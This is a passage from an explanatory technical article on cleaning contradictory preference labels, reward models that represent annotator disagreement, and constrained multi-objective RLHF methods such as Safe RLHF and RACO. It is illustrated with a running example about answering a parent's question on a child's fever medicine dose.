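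3. Each response's score is its number of wins minus its number of losses among the remaining arrows. The program then standardises the scores within the group and uses them to train the policy.

Suppose the judge compares the refusal (A), the general guidance (B), the exact dose (C) and response D, which explains how to work out the dose from the package. D beats all the others. The remaining verdicts form the same cycle as the careful annotator's labels did: A over B, B over C (because C ignores the child's weight) and C over A. Removing any one of them breaks it:

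| Verdict removed | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| C over A | 0 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| A over B | −2 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| B over C | −1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |

Each of the three repairs removes one verdict, so looking for the smallest set of verdicts to remove doesn't help us choose between them. Removing "C over A" keeps the objection to C's missing weight and ranks the exact dose last. Removing "B over C" deletes that objection and ranks the exact dose second, with a score of 0, the group average, so training doesn't discourage it. Averaging the scores from all three repairs gives the same scores as before the repair. In this example, choosing a single repair only adds an arbitrary preference.

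Repairing contradictory preferences by removing the fewest verdicts can remove the wrong one, even when there is only one such repair. Suppose the judge ranks four responses C, D, B, A by helpfulness, but prefers A to C for safety because C gives the exact dose. "A over C" is then the only verdict that appears in every cycle, so the smallest repair removes it. The data then contain no verdict against giving the exact dose.

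The reported training gains are modest. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, it scored 52.7 on Arena-Hard with DGR and 51.4 with each response's raw win rate. The smaller Qwen3-8B scored 52.3 with DGR and 51.8 with raw win rates, which did slightly better than DGR on WritingBench. In another test with a different judge prompt, DGR scored 52.7, compared with 51.2 for raw win rates, 51.6 for removing random verdicts from cycles and 51.0 for reversing random verdicts.

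Each result is the highest score reached at any point in two training runs, so chance could explain some of these differences. It's also unclear how repairing a few cycles could help so much, because DGR gives the policy the same standardised scores as the raw win rates in groups with no cycles or ties. Changing the judge's instructions made about as much difference as repairing its verdicts. The raw win rates scored 51.4 with the prompt that encouraged ties, while DGR scored 51.1 with the prompt that encouraged clear winners.

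### Comparing the cleaning methods

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 cleaning methods on HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4. Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a reward model not used in the cleaning. The table gives average scores for some of the methods. Scores are comparable only within a column.

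| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Drop pairs with low preference strength | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reverse pairs with low preference strength | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Drop if GPT-4o disagrees with the label | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Drop if most of six reward models disagree | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
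| Reverse if most of six reward models disagree | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Drop if all six reward models disagree | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

Dropping labels usually worked better than reversing them. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that most of the six reward models had rejected. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to write product descriptions without any product data. Reversing the label doesn't help if neither response is good. Some of the rejected labels were correct, so reversing them created new errors.

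Dropping pairs where most of six existing reward models ranked the rejected response above the chosen one gave the highest score on every dataset. The six models came from different developers and had different designs, so they may be less likely than models trained on the dataset to repeat its mistakes. They may still give high scores to the same kinds of responses as the reward model that scored the results.

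On PKU-SafeRLHF, the majority rule raised the score to 8.48, while the unanimous rule lowered it to 3.27, about half the score without cleaning. This is puzzling because the unanimous rule should be the more cautious choice. It drops only the pairs that all six models reject, which are some of the pairs that the majority rule drops. Yeh and Li don't explain the difference. Repeated training runs would show how much of it is due to chance.

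The majority rule also failed in some other settings. With CPO, another preference training method, it lowered the HelpSteer2 score from 6.92 to 4.31. Yeh and Li also tested Chowdhury and colleagues' noise-corrected DPO. On uncleaned data, it scored below ordinary DPO on all four datasets, with 4.24 against 6.00 on HH-RLHF, for example. Chowdhury and colleagues had found that their loss helped on data with artificial random errors. The datasets' original labels may contain errors of a different kind, but a poorly chosen flip rate or other training settings could also explain the result.

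### When a correct warning looks like a mistake

The main objection to cleaning is that it can remove a correct label because few others agree with it. Suppose most annotators like the exact dose, but a few notice that it ignores the child's weight. The reward models will probably favour the dose, and a majority vote will too, so cleaning would remove the labels the developers most need. Refusals may be especially vulnerable, since the reward models in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* learned to prefer them mainly by memorising individual pairs. Yeh and Li acknowledge that cleaning may remove minority views. They add that their benchmark can't measure how many correct labels a method discards, because nobody knows which labels are correct.

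Leaving mistakes in the data can be dangerous too. If annotators overlook that the child's weight is missing, the reward model learns from their labels to favour a dose that might poison a child. Cleaning helped most on harmful prompts in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, and the six-model majority vote helped most on PKU-SafeRLHF. But these results are averages, so they don't show what happened to rare warnings.

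Random labelling mistakes may also harm safety less than expected, since accuracy on safety questions in *Beyond Binary Preferences* stayed above 74% unless every label was random. Systematic mistakes are probably more dangerous and harder for these methods to find, because the models and the majority may make the same mistakes.

Developers can test whether a cleaning method removes correct labels that favour safety by comparing how often it discards labels for the safer response and labels for the more helpful one in conflict pairs. If it discards 40% of the labels for the safer response and 10% of those for the more helpful one, it may be removing correct safety labels along with the mistakes.

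New annotators who know the safety rule but haven't seen the original labels should then label a sample of both the discarded and the kept pairs. Asking the original annotators to confirm their choices is unreliable. In an experiment, Wu asked 50 people to choose between two responses, then sometimes showed them the rejected one as their own choice and asked them to justify it. They noticed only 9% of 200 such swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and then praised the other response as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

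Developers can also add pairs for which specialists have agreed on the correct warning, and count how many the cleaning method keeps. The sample needs to be reasonably large, because a method that keeps all 60 such pairs could still be removing up to about 5% of similar warnings.

To find out whether cleaning has changed the reward model, developers can train it on the original data, on the cleaned data, and on the original data with as many pairs deleted at random as cleaning removed. The random deletions show how much of the difference comes from having less data. Developers should test all three models on new conflict pairs covered by the safety rule, since average accuracy could improve even as the warnings disappear. If the cleaned model scores the unsafe response higher more often, developers can exempt labels that mention a safety risk from automatic cleaning and have people review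 them.

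## Reward models that represent disagreement

Cleaning makes sense when one of two contradictory labels is a mistake. If both annotators meant what they chose, developers can instead train a reward model that keeps the disagreement, and decide separately how to act on it. Four designs do this:

| Design | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional | A prompt and a response | A range of possible scores |
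| Mixture | A prompt and a response | One score for each group of annotators |
| Context-conditioned | A prompt, a response and a criterion or user profile | One score for that criterion or user |
| General preference | A prompt and two responses | The chance that people prefer the first response |

To compare them, suppose 60% of annotators want a full answer to the fever question and 40% mainly fear an overdose. Within each group, choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with these rewards:

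| | A, refusal | B, general guidance | C, exact dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-answer group (60%) | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Overdose group (40%) | 3 | 2 | −3 |

In the pooled labels, annotators prefer C to A 60% of the time, C to B 57% of the time, and B to A 64% of the time. C has the highest Borda count, so standard training ranks it first, even though two in five annotators consider it by far the worst answer.

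### A spread of scores

Distributional preference learning (DPL), which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, assumes that a response's value depends partly on things the reward model can't see, such as who labelled the pair. In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first response is

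$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x,y_1)-\mu(x,y_2)}{\sqrt{\sigma(x,y_1)^2+\sigma(x,y_2)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. Training minimises −log P for the response the annotator chose. The model can therefore explain an even split in two ways, with similar means or with a wide spread. A categorical version outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores, so it can also represent two opposing camps. In both versions, the spread stands for disagreement rather than a shortage of data, so more labels won't necessarily shrink it.

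Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on HH-RLHF, where the annotators' objective is the hidden information. Since the prompts usually reveal the objective, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs according to the opposite objective. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as a reward model and tested it on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful response, and the jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which the model scored the harmful response higher.

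| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, mean score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, low quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, low quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

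The low quantile is a cautious score because the response's reward has only a 1% chance of falling below it. In the mean-and-variance version, it equals μ − 2.33σ. One prompt asked for an encyclopaedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful article had a higher mean reward than the refusal, but its spread was wide enough to make its low quantile lower.

All of the improvement came from the low quantile, since DPL's mean scores did worse than the standard model. The paper concludes that caution doesn't harm accuracy, but both cautious models were about two points less accurate on helpfulness than the standard model. The relabelling also limits what we can learn from the experiment about human disagreement, because GPT-3.5 agreed with the original annotator only 63% of the time even when it used the same objective. The experiment tested how reward models choose between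 two given responses, not how a policy behaves after training on their scores.

The spreads can also show that a dataset mixes objectives. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of total variation in scores that came from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each response. For the mean-and-variance version, this share was 0.89 with helpfulness labels and 0.77 with harmlessness labels, but 0.53 with both. Training the model did not require a record of which objective each label followed.

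Ranking responses by a low quantile can be too cautious. Suppose a refusal has a mean score of 0 and no spread, while general guidance has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The model predicts that 98% of people prefer the guidance, but the guidance's low quantile is −0.33, below the refusal's 0, so the refusal ranks higher. Yan and colleagues warn that optimising only for the worst case often gives mediocre results everywhere, so they maximise a weighted average of an ordinary reward and a worst-case reward. The spreads in their method represent the reward model's confidence rather than disagreement between people, but developers could combine DPL's mean and low quantile in the same way.

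In the 60/40 example, the labels don't determine the spreads. Suppose A has a mean of 0, and A and B both have a standard deviation of 1. To fit the three percentages, B must have a mean of 0.49, and C must have a mean of 2.07 and a standard deviation of 8.4. C has the highest mean, but B has the highest low quantile. If B's standard deviation is 3, the same percentages can be fitted equally well with a different mean for B and a different mean and standard deviation for C, and A, the refusal, has the highest low quantile. The network has to infer the spreads from other comparisons, so the cautious choice depends on how well what it learns from them applies to this prompt.

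### Groups with different rewards

A mixture model assumes that annotators belong to a few groups and learns a reward model for each. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit it in three steps:

1. For each annotator, calculate how probable each reward model makes all of that person's labels, and assign the person to the model with the highest probability.
2. Retrain each reward model on the labels of the annotators assigned to it.
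3. Repeat both steps until the results settle.

Suppose an annotator chose A over B and B over C. The full-answer group's rewards give these two choices a combined probability of 0.6%, while the overdose group's rewards give them 73%, so the method assigns the annotator to the overdose group. The method needs several labels per person and a record of who gave each one.

The developers must still train one policy for everyone. Chakraborty and colleagues use the MaxMin rule, which looks for the policy whose worst-off group does as well as possible:

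$$\max_\pi\;\min_k\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here r_k is the reward model for group k. At each training step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the rule selects B from the fever responses, because B gives both groups 2, whereas the worst-off group gets 0 from A and −3 from C.

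In a first experiment with GPT-2 and film reviews, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive text and 20% wanted short text. A policy trained with a single reward model wrote positive but long-winded reviews, while the MaxMin policy wrote positive, short ones. A second experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating 60 annotators from two groups with different tastes. After four rounds, the fitting procedure had assigned every annotator to the correct group. A single reward model predicted the smaller group's preferences with 70% accuracy when the groups were equal in size, 49% when the other group was twice as large, and 42% when it was ten times as large.

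GPT-4 also compared the final policies' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. For one pair of groups, the MaxMin policy won 57.5% of comparisons judged by the first group's preferences and 60.0% judged by the second's. A single-reward policy trained on data with ten times as many users from the first group won 55.1% and 45.1%. However, Chakraborty and colleagues describe fitting their mixture to groups of equal size, so a single-reward policy trained on equal groups is a fairer comparison. That policy won 56.0% and 52.0%, which leaves MaxMin with a smaller advantage. The test also had only 50 prompts, and real annotators may be harder to sort into groups than copies of GPT-4 with distinct instructions. *MPO* (2025) adds that training several reward models is expensive and that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable.

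The MaxMin rule also requires a common zero and scale for the groups' scores, which developers have to choose because comparisons can't provide them. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores still has no effect on its predicted preferences, but it can change which group is worst off. If we add 6 to the overdose group's three scores, MaxMin gives the exact dose three quarters of the time and general guidance the rest. The formula also averages each group's reward over all prompts before taking the minimum, so a group that gets terrible answers to a few dangerous questions may still seem well off.

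### The missing criterion as an input

Some disagreement disappears once annotators know what the user needs. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues use the example of a medical question whose best answer depends on whether the user is a doctor. They give the reward model this information, which they call the context, along with the prompt and response.

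The system can then go wrong by misjudging the context or by misjudging the responses in that context. Let Δ be the true reward gap between two responses, with hats for estimates. If the true context is c and the system guesses ĉ, then

$$|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|\;\le\;|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c|+|\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

Suppose a parent's main concern is avoiding an overdose. The true gap between C and B is then −5, and the reward model estimates it at −4.5, an error of 0.5. If the system wrongly treats the parent as wanting a full answer, it uses a gap of 3 instead, which adds 7.5 to the error, so better scoring would hardly help.

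Reward models can also ignore the context. To train and test for this, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of over 20,000 examples in which every context has a counterpart that reverses the preferred response, so a model that ignores the context would do no better than chance. A seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on this data used context better than GPT-4 Turbo and the much larger Llama 3 70B. They also found that 16 to 32 of a user's choices were enough to infer a useful profile. But GPT-4 Turbo generated the dataset under instructions meant to avoid ambiguity, whereas a real user, such as a worried parent, may type one line without any explanation.

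For the fever question, a context-conditioned model ranks C first if the context specifies a full answer and A first if it specifies the least risk of an overdose. If the context is unknown, developers can average the scores over the possible contexts. With weights of 60% and 40%, the averages are 1.2 for A, 2.0 for B and 1.8 for C, so B ranks first. Adding a constant to one group's scores doesn't change this order, but changing their scale can. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to more consistent choices produces larger reward gaps, so averaging gives more weight to people who choose consistently, whether or not they care more.

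### Predicting each comparison directly

A general preference model reads both responses together and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. It doesn't score each response separately, so its predictions can form a cycle. Bradley-Terry training turns the earlier cycle of three 70% majorities into a tie, but a general preference model can reproduce all three percentages. Mean-and-variance DPL can't, because it always gives the response with the higher mean more than a 50% chance of being preferred.

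Without scores, a policy has nothing to maximise. Nash learning solves this by imagining a game between two policies, in which each writes a response and the one that people prefer wins. It looks for a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that this solution is the same as an older voting rule called maximal lotteries. In the 70% cycle, the policy gives each response a third of the time. Any single response wins against this policy (50 + 70 + 30)/3 = 50% of the time, so no rival has an advantage.

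The probabilities change if the cycle is uneven. Suppose 60% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 90% prefer C to A. The equilibrium policy then gives A 29% of the time, B 57% and C 14%. This is awkward for a safety question because parents who ask the same question would get different answers, and one in seven would get the exact dose.

The 60/40 example has no cycle. C beats each of the other responses, so the equilibrium policy always gives C. Adding more refusals or rewordings to the data doesn't change this as long as C still beats them all, although it can change the Borda winner. But the policy would also give C every time if C won each comparison by only 51% to 49%.

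### Comparing their choices

| Method | Choice in the 60/40 example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | C | Highest Borda count |
| DPL, mean score | C | Highest mean |
| DPL, low quantile | B or A | Depends on spreads that the labels leave open |
| Mixture with MaxMin | B | Best result for the worst-off group |
| Context-conditioned, known context | C or A | Depends on the criterion |
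| Context-conditioned, averaged | B | Highest average reward |
| General preference with Nash learning | C | Wins every majority vote |

The experiments don't show which of these choices would work best in a deployed assistant. They compared DPL and the MaxMin rule each only with ordinary reward models, using models of at most seven billion parameters. Language models produced many of the DPL labels and acted as all the annotators in the larger MaxMin experiment. Even a large trial would need a measure of success, and the overdose group and the full-answer group would probably disagree about which measure to use.

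### Every aggregation rule makes a value judgment

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argue that the Bradley-Terry model's assumption of one true quality fails when people have different values. They suggest borrowing from social choice theory, which judges voting rules by requirements called axioms. Two are central here:

- Pareto optimality: if every voter prefers one response to another, the first must get the higher reward.
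- Pairwise majority consistency: if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rewards must produce that ranking.

In the 60/40 example, the majority ranking is C, B, A. Choosing B to protect the worst-off group violates the majority axiom, while choosing C leaves 40% of people with an answer they consider dangerous. We can't determine from the labels which is worse, and a better voting rule can't remove every such choice. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair without regard to the other options, and avoid letting one person decide everything.

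Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count if the reward model can give each response any score and annotators compare all pairs equally often. This ranking satisfies Pareto optimality but can violate majority consistency. Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training can violate both when the score must be a weighted sum of fixed features.

Hollender and Kraiczy use an example with only one annotator to explain how training can reverse a unanimous preference. In a version with specific numbers, each response has two features, with a at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c at (−0.01, 0.01). The annotator values a response at half its first feature plus its second, which gives 0.5 for a, 0 for b and 0.005 for c, so she prefers c to b. If the squares of the reward model's weights must add up to 1, the loss is lowest when almost all the weight goes to the first feature, because both comparisons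 with a involve a large difference in that feature. The reward model then gives c about −0.01 and b 0, so it wrongly ranks b above c. Real training may not limit the weights explicitly, but disagreement between annotators has a similar effect because opposite labels penalise large reward gaps in both directions.

Hollender and Kraiczy apply this to written principles by treating each principle as a voter. A response could be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward. They show that this problem can persist if the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network, and they conjecture that it extends to transformers, the networks behind language models. Their proofs use responses chosen to produce a failure, so they don't show how often such failures happen in practice.

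Better data may restore Pareto optimality. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this happens for linear rewards if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and have equal length. Majority consistency can still fail, but they question whether it is always desirable. If two groups want different things, it can require the reward model to switch entirely from one group's view to the other's when a few people change sides.

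*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) enforces both axioms by adding a small correction to each response's score. If the majority preferences contain a cycle, the method drops enough of them to break it but keeps every unanimous preference. New responses have no correction, so the researchers also developed a version that penalises mistakes in the linear part of the score. On a real dataset with labels from individual annotators, this version's linear rewards violated the axioms 16% less often than those from Bradley-Terry training. The improvement is modest and concerns linear rewards rather than a fully trained language model.

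### Limits that apply to everyone

Safety limits arguably shouldn't depend on what a user says they want. A context-conditioned model would give the exact dose to any parent who asked for a complete answer, and someone who wanted instructions for a weapon could ask for a complete answer too.

The MaxMin rule can give a small group too much power because it ignores group size. Suppose a third group, 1% of annotators, values the refusal at −10, general guidance at −8 and the exact dose at 1. MaxMin had always chosen general guidance, but it would now give the exact dose 71% of the time. A low quantile can instead let a few very cautious annotators turn answers to delicate questions into refusals.

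Developers can reply that a model of disagreement doesn't have to set the safety limits. They could first rule out any response that states a dose without knowing the child's weight, then use people's preferences to choose among the rest. With C excluded, a parent who asks for a full answer gets B. MaxMin also selects B, even with the extreme group included. Nash learning does too, because 64% of people prefer B to A. A parent who wants the least possible risk can still get A. Preferences about length or format could vary within the same limits.

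A fixed rule can still depend on the facts of a request. Under the same rule, the second parent, who supplied the child's weight and the dosing table, could get an exact dose while the first could not. This works only if the facts are true, and users can make up a weight as easily as they can make up a preference.

Fixed limits also require a value judgment. If 60% of annotators want the response to give the exact dose, a rule against giving it overrides them, so the developers need a reason other than the vote, such as the risk to a child who has no say in it. They also need separate judgments of which responses break the rule, like the safe/unsafe labels in PKU-SafeRLHF.

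## Training with several safety objectives at once

Once developers have one score for helpfulness and another for harm, they need a way to train a policy on both. They can add the scores together with fixed weights, maximise helpfulness under a limit on harm, or compute a training step for each objective and adjust the steps where they clash. Suppose two models score the fever responses as follows, with harm expressed as a cost:

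| | A, refusal | B, general guidance | C, exact dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, r | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Cost, c | 0 | 1 | 4 |

### Weighted sums

The simplest method scores each response as r − λc, where r is its helpfulness, c is its cost and λ is the weight given to cost. A always scores 0, B scores 2 − λ and C scores 3 − 4λ. C scores highest if λ is below 1/3, B if λ is between 1/3 and 2, and A if λ is above 2. Raising λ from 0.3 to 0.4 therefore changes the best answer from C to B for every parent, and B remains the best answer if λ is then raised to 1.9.

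Some compromise responses never score highest, whatever the weight. If B's helpfulness were 0.5 instead of 2, B would beat A only with λ below 0.5, and beat C only with λ above 0.83. No λ meets both conditions, so developers could try every weight and never get B's general guidance.

Methods based on DPO have no separate scores to add, so they usually add the losses. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, for example, adds one DPO loss for each objective. Adding losses has a different effect from adding scores. Suppose helpfulness favours C over B with a weight of 0.8, and harmlessness favours B over C with a weight of 0.2. The combined loss on this pair is the same as for an 80/20 vote in favour of C, so training gives C a lead of 1.39. C gets this lead regardless of how harmful it is, whether it's slightly risky or could kill a child.

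Some methods include the objectives' weights in the prompt, so that users can change the balance after training. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* reports that under one such method, MO-ODPO, responses generated with different weights had substantially overlapping rewards. The weights therefore gave users only loose control.

### A limit on average cost

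To choose a weight, developers have to decide how much helpfulness a unit of harm is worth. They may find it easier to decide how much harm is acceptable. Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a reward model on helpfulness comparisons and a separate cost model on harmlessness comparisons and safe/unsafe labels. It then looks for the policy with the highest average reward whose average cost stays within a limit d:

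$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le d$$

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model also applies, but the examples here leave it out unless they mention it.

Training can't easily follow a strict limit, so the method turns the problem into a contest between the policy and a multiplier λ, using a formula called the Lagrangian:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ \ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]-d\big)$$

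For any fixed λ, the best policy is the same as for the weighted sum, because λd is a constant. The difference is that training now finds the weight. After each update of the policy, the algorithm compares the recent average cost $\hat C_k$ with the limit and adjusts the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\alpha(\hat C_k-d)\big)$$

The multiplier rises when the policy is over the limit and falls when it is under. The constant α sets the step size.

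Safe RLHF applies the adjustment to the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k(\hat C_k-d)$$

A multiplier close to zero therefore changes slowly. With α = 0.1 and an average cost one unit over the limit, a multiplier of 1 grows by about 10% in one step, compared with only 0.1% for a multiplier of 0.01.

Suppose the limit is 2, α is 0.05 and λ starts at 0.3. With the simpler update, the policy gives C, whose cost of 4 is above the limit, so λ rises to 0.4. The policy then switches to B, whose cost of 1 is below the limit, so λ falls to 0.35 and, after a second step with B, to 0.3, and the cycle repeats. Over many steps the policy gives C a third of the time, so the average cost is exactly 2. But the finished policy gives either B to everyone or C to everyone, depending on when training stops.

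Agnihotri (2025) observes in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* that Lagrangian methods often oscillate in this way or enforce their constraints only weakly. The penalty for moving away from the starting model helps because it makes the policy change gradually. If A, B and C are equally likely at the start and β is 0.1, the multiplier can settle at about 0.36, where the policy gives C a third of the time and B the rest.

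### What an average limit allows

That policy meets the limit of 2, yet a third of parents receive a response with a cost of 4. Under a limit on average cost, such a mixture can even be preferred to a safer response. If B's helpfulness were 0.5 and the limit were 1, the best policy would give the exact dose to a quarter of parents and refuse the rest. Its average helpfulness would be 0.75 and its average cost 1. Giving everyone B would have the same average cost but a helpfulness of only 0.5.

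Averaging over prompts makes this easier to miss. If fever questions are 1% of all prompts and the other answers have a cost of zero, giving every parent the exact dose raises the average cost by only 0.04. In Safe RLHF, safe responses can have negative costs, so very safe answers to ordinary questions can offset dangerous answers to a few other questions.

Developers can instead limit the excess, which is the amount by which an answer's cost exceeds the highest acceptable cost. If the highest acceptable cost is 1, the excess is max(0, c − 1), which is 0 for A and B and 3 for C. Safe answers can no longer offset dangerous ones, because the excess is never negative. A limit of 0.03 on the average excess for fever questions would allow the exact dose in at most 1% of answers. Developers would need to apply this limit to fever questions separately, or the other prompts would dilute the excess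 again.

### What the multiplier reveals

At the optimum, the multiplier is the price of the constraint, meaning how much average helpfulness would rise if developers loosened the limit by one unit:

| Limit on average cost | Best policy | Average helpfulness | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A and B equally often | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | Always B | 2 | Anything from 1/3 to 2 |
| 2 | B two thirds of the time, C one third | 2.33 | 1/3 |
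| 5 | Always C | 3 | 0 |

When the cost limit is 0.5, raising it by 0.1 increases helpfulness by 0.2, because the policy can replace refusals with general guidance. When the limit is 2, the same change increases helpfulness by only 0.033, because the policy is replacing general guidance with exact doses. Developers can therefore treat a high multiplier as a sign that the limit is forcing many refusals.

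Multipliers for different constraints aren't directly comparable. If developers doubled a constraint's limit and all its cost scores, the policy would stay the same but the multiplier would halve. So a multiplier of 2 for privacy and 0.5 for medical safety doesn't mean that privacy matters more.

A multiplier of zero means that the constraint isn't binding. With a limit of 5, the policy stays below the limit even when it always gives C, so loosening the limit gains nothing. The constraint still protects users, because if the policy later finds a more helpful response with a cost of 6, the multiplier rises and makes that response less attractive. Without the constraint, nothing in training would discourage that response.

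Developers can't tell these situations apart by the multiplier alone. Suppose the cost model never learned that the right dose depends on the child's weight, and gives C a cost of 0. The measured cost never reaches the limit, the multiplier falls to zero and the policy gives every parent the exact dose. To find out whether a multiplier of zero means the policy is following the rule, developers have to run the cost model on responses they know break it.

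### When no policy can meet the limits

Suppose the developers want the shortest answers that keep average cost at or below 0.5 and average helpfulness at or above 2. No mixture of A, B and C meets both limits. The most helpful policy with an average cost of 0.5 gives A and B equally often, and its average helpfulness is 1.

Let λ be the multiplier for cost and μ the multiplier for helpfulness. For each of the three responses, and so for any mixture of them, helpfulness is at most twice the cost. In one step, λ changes by α(c − 0.5) and μ by α(2 − r), so 2λ + μ changes by

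$$\alpha\big(2c-1+2-r\big)=\alpha\big(1+2c-r\big)\ \ge\ \alpha$$

where c and r are now the policy's averages. The sum grows by at least α at every step, so the multipliers can't settle. If cost dominates, the policy refuses and μ rises. If helpfulness dominates, it gives longer answers and λ rises. Meanwhile, the original goal of keeping answers short has less and less influence.

The developers must then change the constraints or find a better response. They can relax the cost limit to 1, which B satisfies, or rank the constraints and allow responses to violate the lower-ranked one. A better response might be D, which explains how to work out the dose from the package. If D had a helpfulness of 2.5 and a cost of 0.5, it would meet both limits.

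A rising multiplier doesn't prove that the constraints are incompatible. The policy may need more training, or it may never have produced a response like D, in which case reinforcement learning had nothing like D to reward. Adding a few examples of D to the training data would test the second explanation before anyone relaxes a safety limit.

### Adjusting conflicting gradients

A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises a loss fastest, so training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. With several objectives, a step that lowers one loss can raise another. Suppose a model has only two parameters, the gradient of the helpfulness loss is (4, 0) and the gradient of the harmlessness loss is (−1, 1). Their average is (1.5, 0.5). Per unit of step size, moving against this average lowers the helpfulness loss by 6 but raises the harmlessness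 loss by 1. Moving against (0.94, 1.06) instead lowers the helpfulness loss by 3.8 and the harmlessness loss by 0.12.

An existing method called CAGrad finds such directions by choosing, from the steps within a set distance of the weighted average, the one whose smallest improvement on any objective is largest. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, apply it to DPO losses under the name RACO. They found that the correction CAGrad adds to the weighted average could shift training too far towards an objective with a small weight, so they limit each objective's share of the correction to its weight. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the shares would be 0.1 and 0.9, the second share drops to 0.2. The algorithm then rescales the correction to its usual length, so the low-weight objective still provides two thirds of it. If that objective provides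 all of the correction, the limit has no effect because rescaling reverses it.

Chen and colleagues prove that if RACO's training converges, it reaches a point where no small change can lower all the losses at once and where the weighted sum of losses is flat. Ordinary training on the weighted sum also moves toward a flat point, so the theorem doesn't show that RACO finds a better compromise. RACO's advantage must come from the path it takes or the point where training stops.

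On a conflict pair, DPO raises the gap between the two responses for one objective and lowers the same gap for the other, so the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. No adjustment can help both objectives on that pair, so any joint improvement has to come from other pairs.

Chen and colleagues' first experiment used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Each pair had a human label for quality and an automatic label that favoured the shorter summary, and the two labels disagreed on 60% of pairs. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three tested methods improved the quality of Llama-3.1-8B's preferences, but only RACO also improved their conciseness. The measure for each objective was the average of σ(z), where z is the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected summaries. On a pair where the labels disagree, the two values are σ(z) and σ(−z),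 which add up to 1. Any gain in the two averages combined must therefore come from the 40% of pairs on which the shorter summary was also the better one.

The safety experiment trained versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B on helpfulness and harmlessness labels from PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, then compared RACO's answers with those of two other methods. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, RACO's win rates ranged from 53% to 77%. With less weight on helpfulness, at least six of its win rates were below 50%, and the lowest was 43%. All the win rates are consistent with a test of 83 prompts in which ties counted as half a win. If the test had 83 prompts, chance could explain any win rate between about 40% and 60%.

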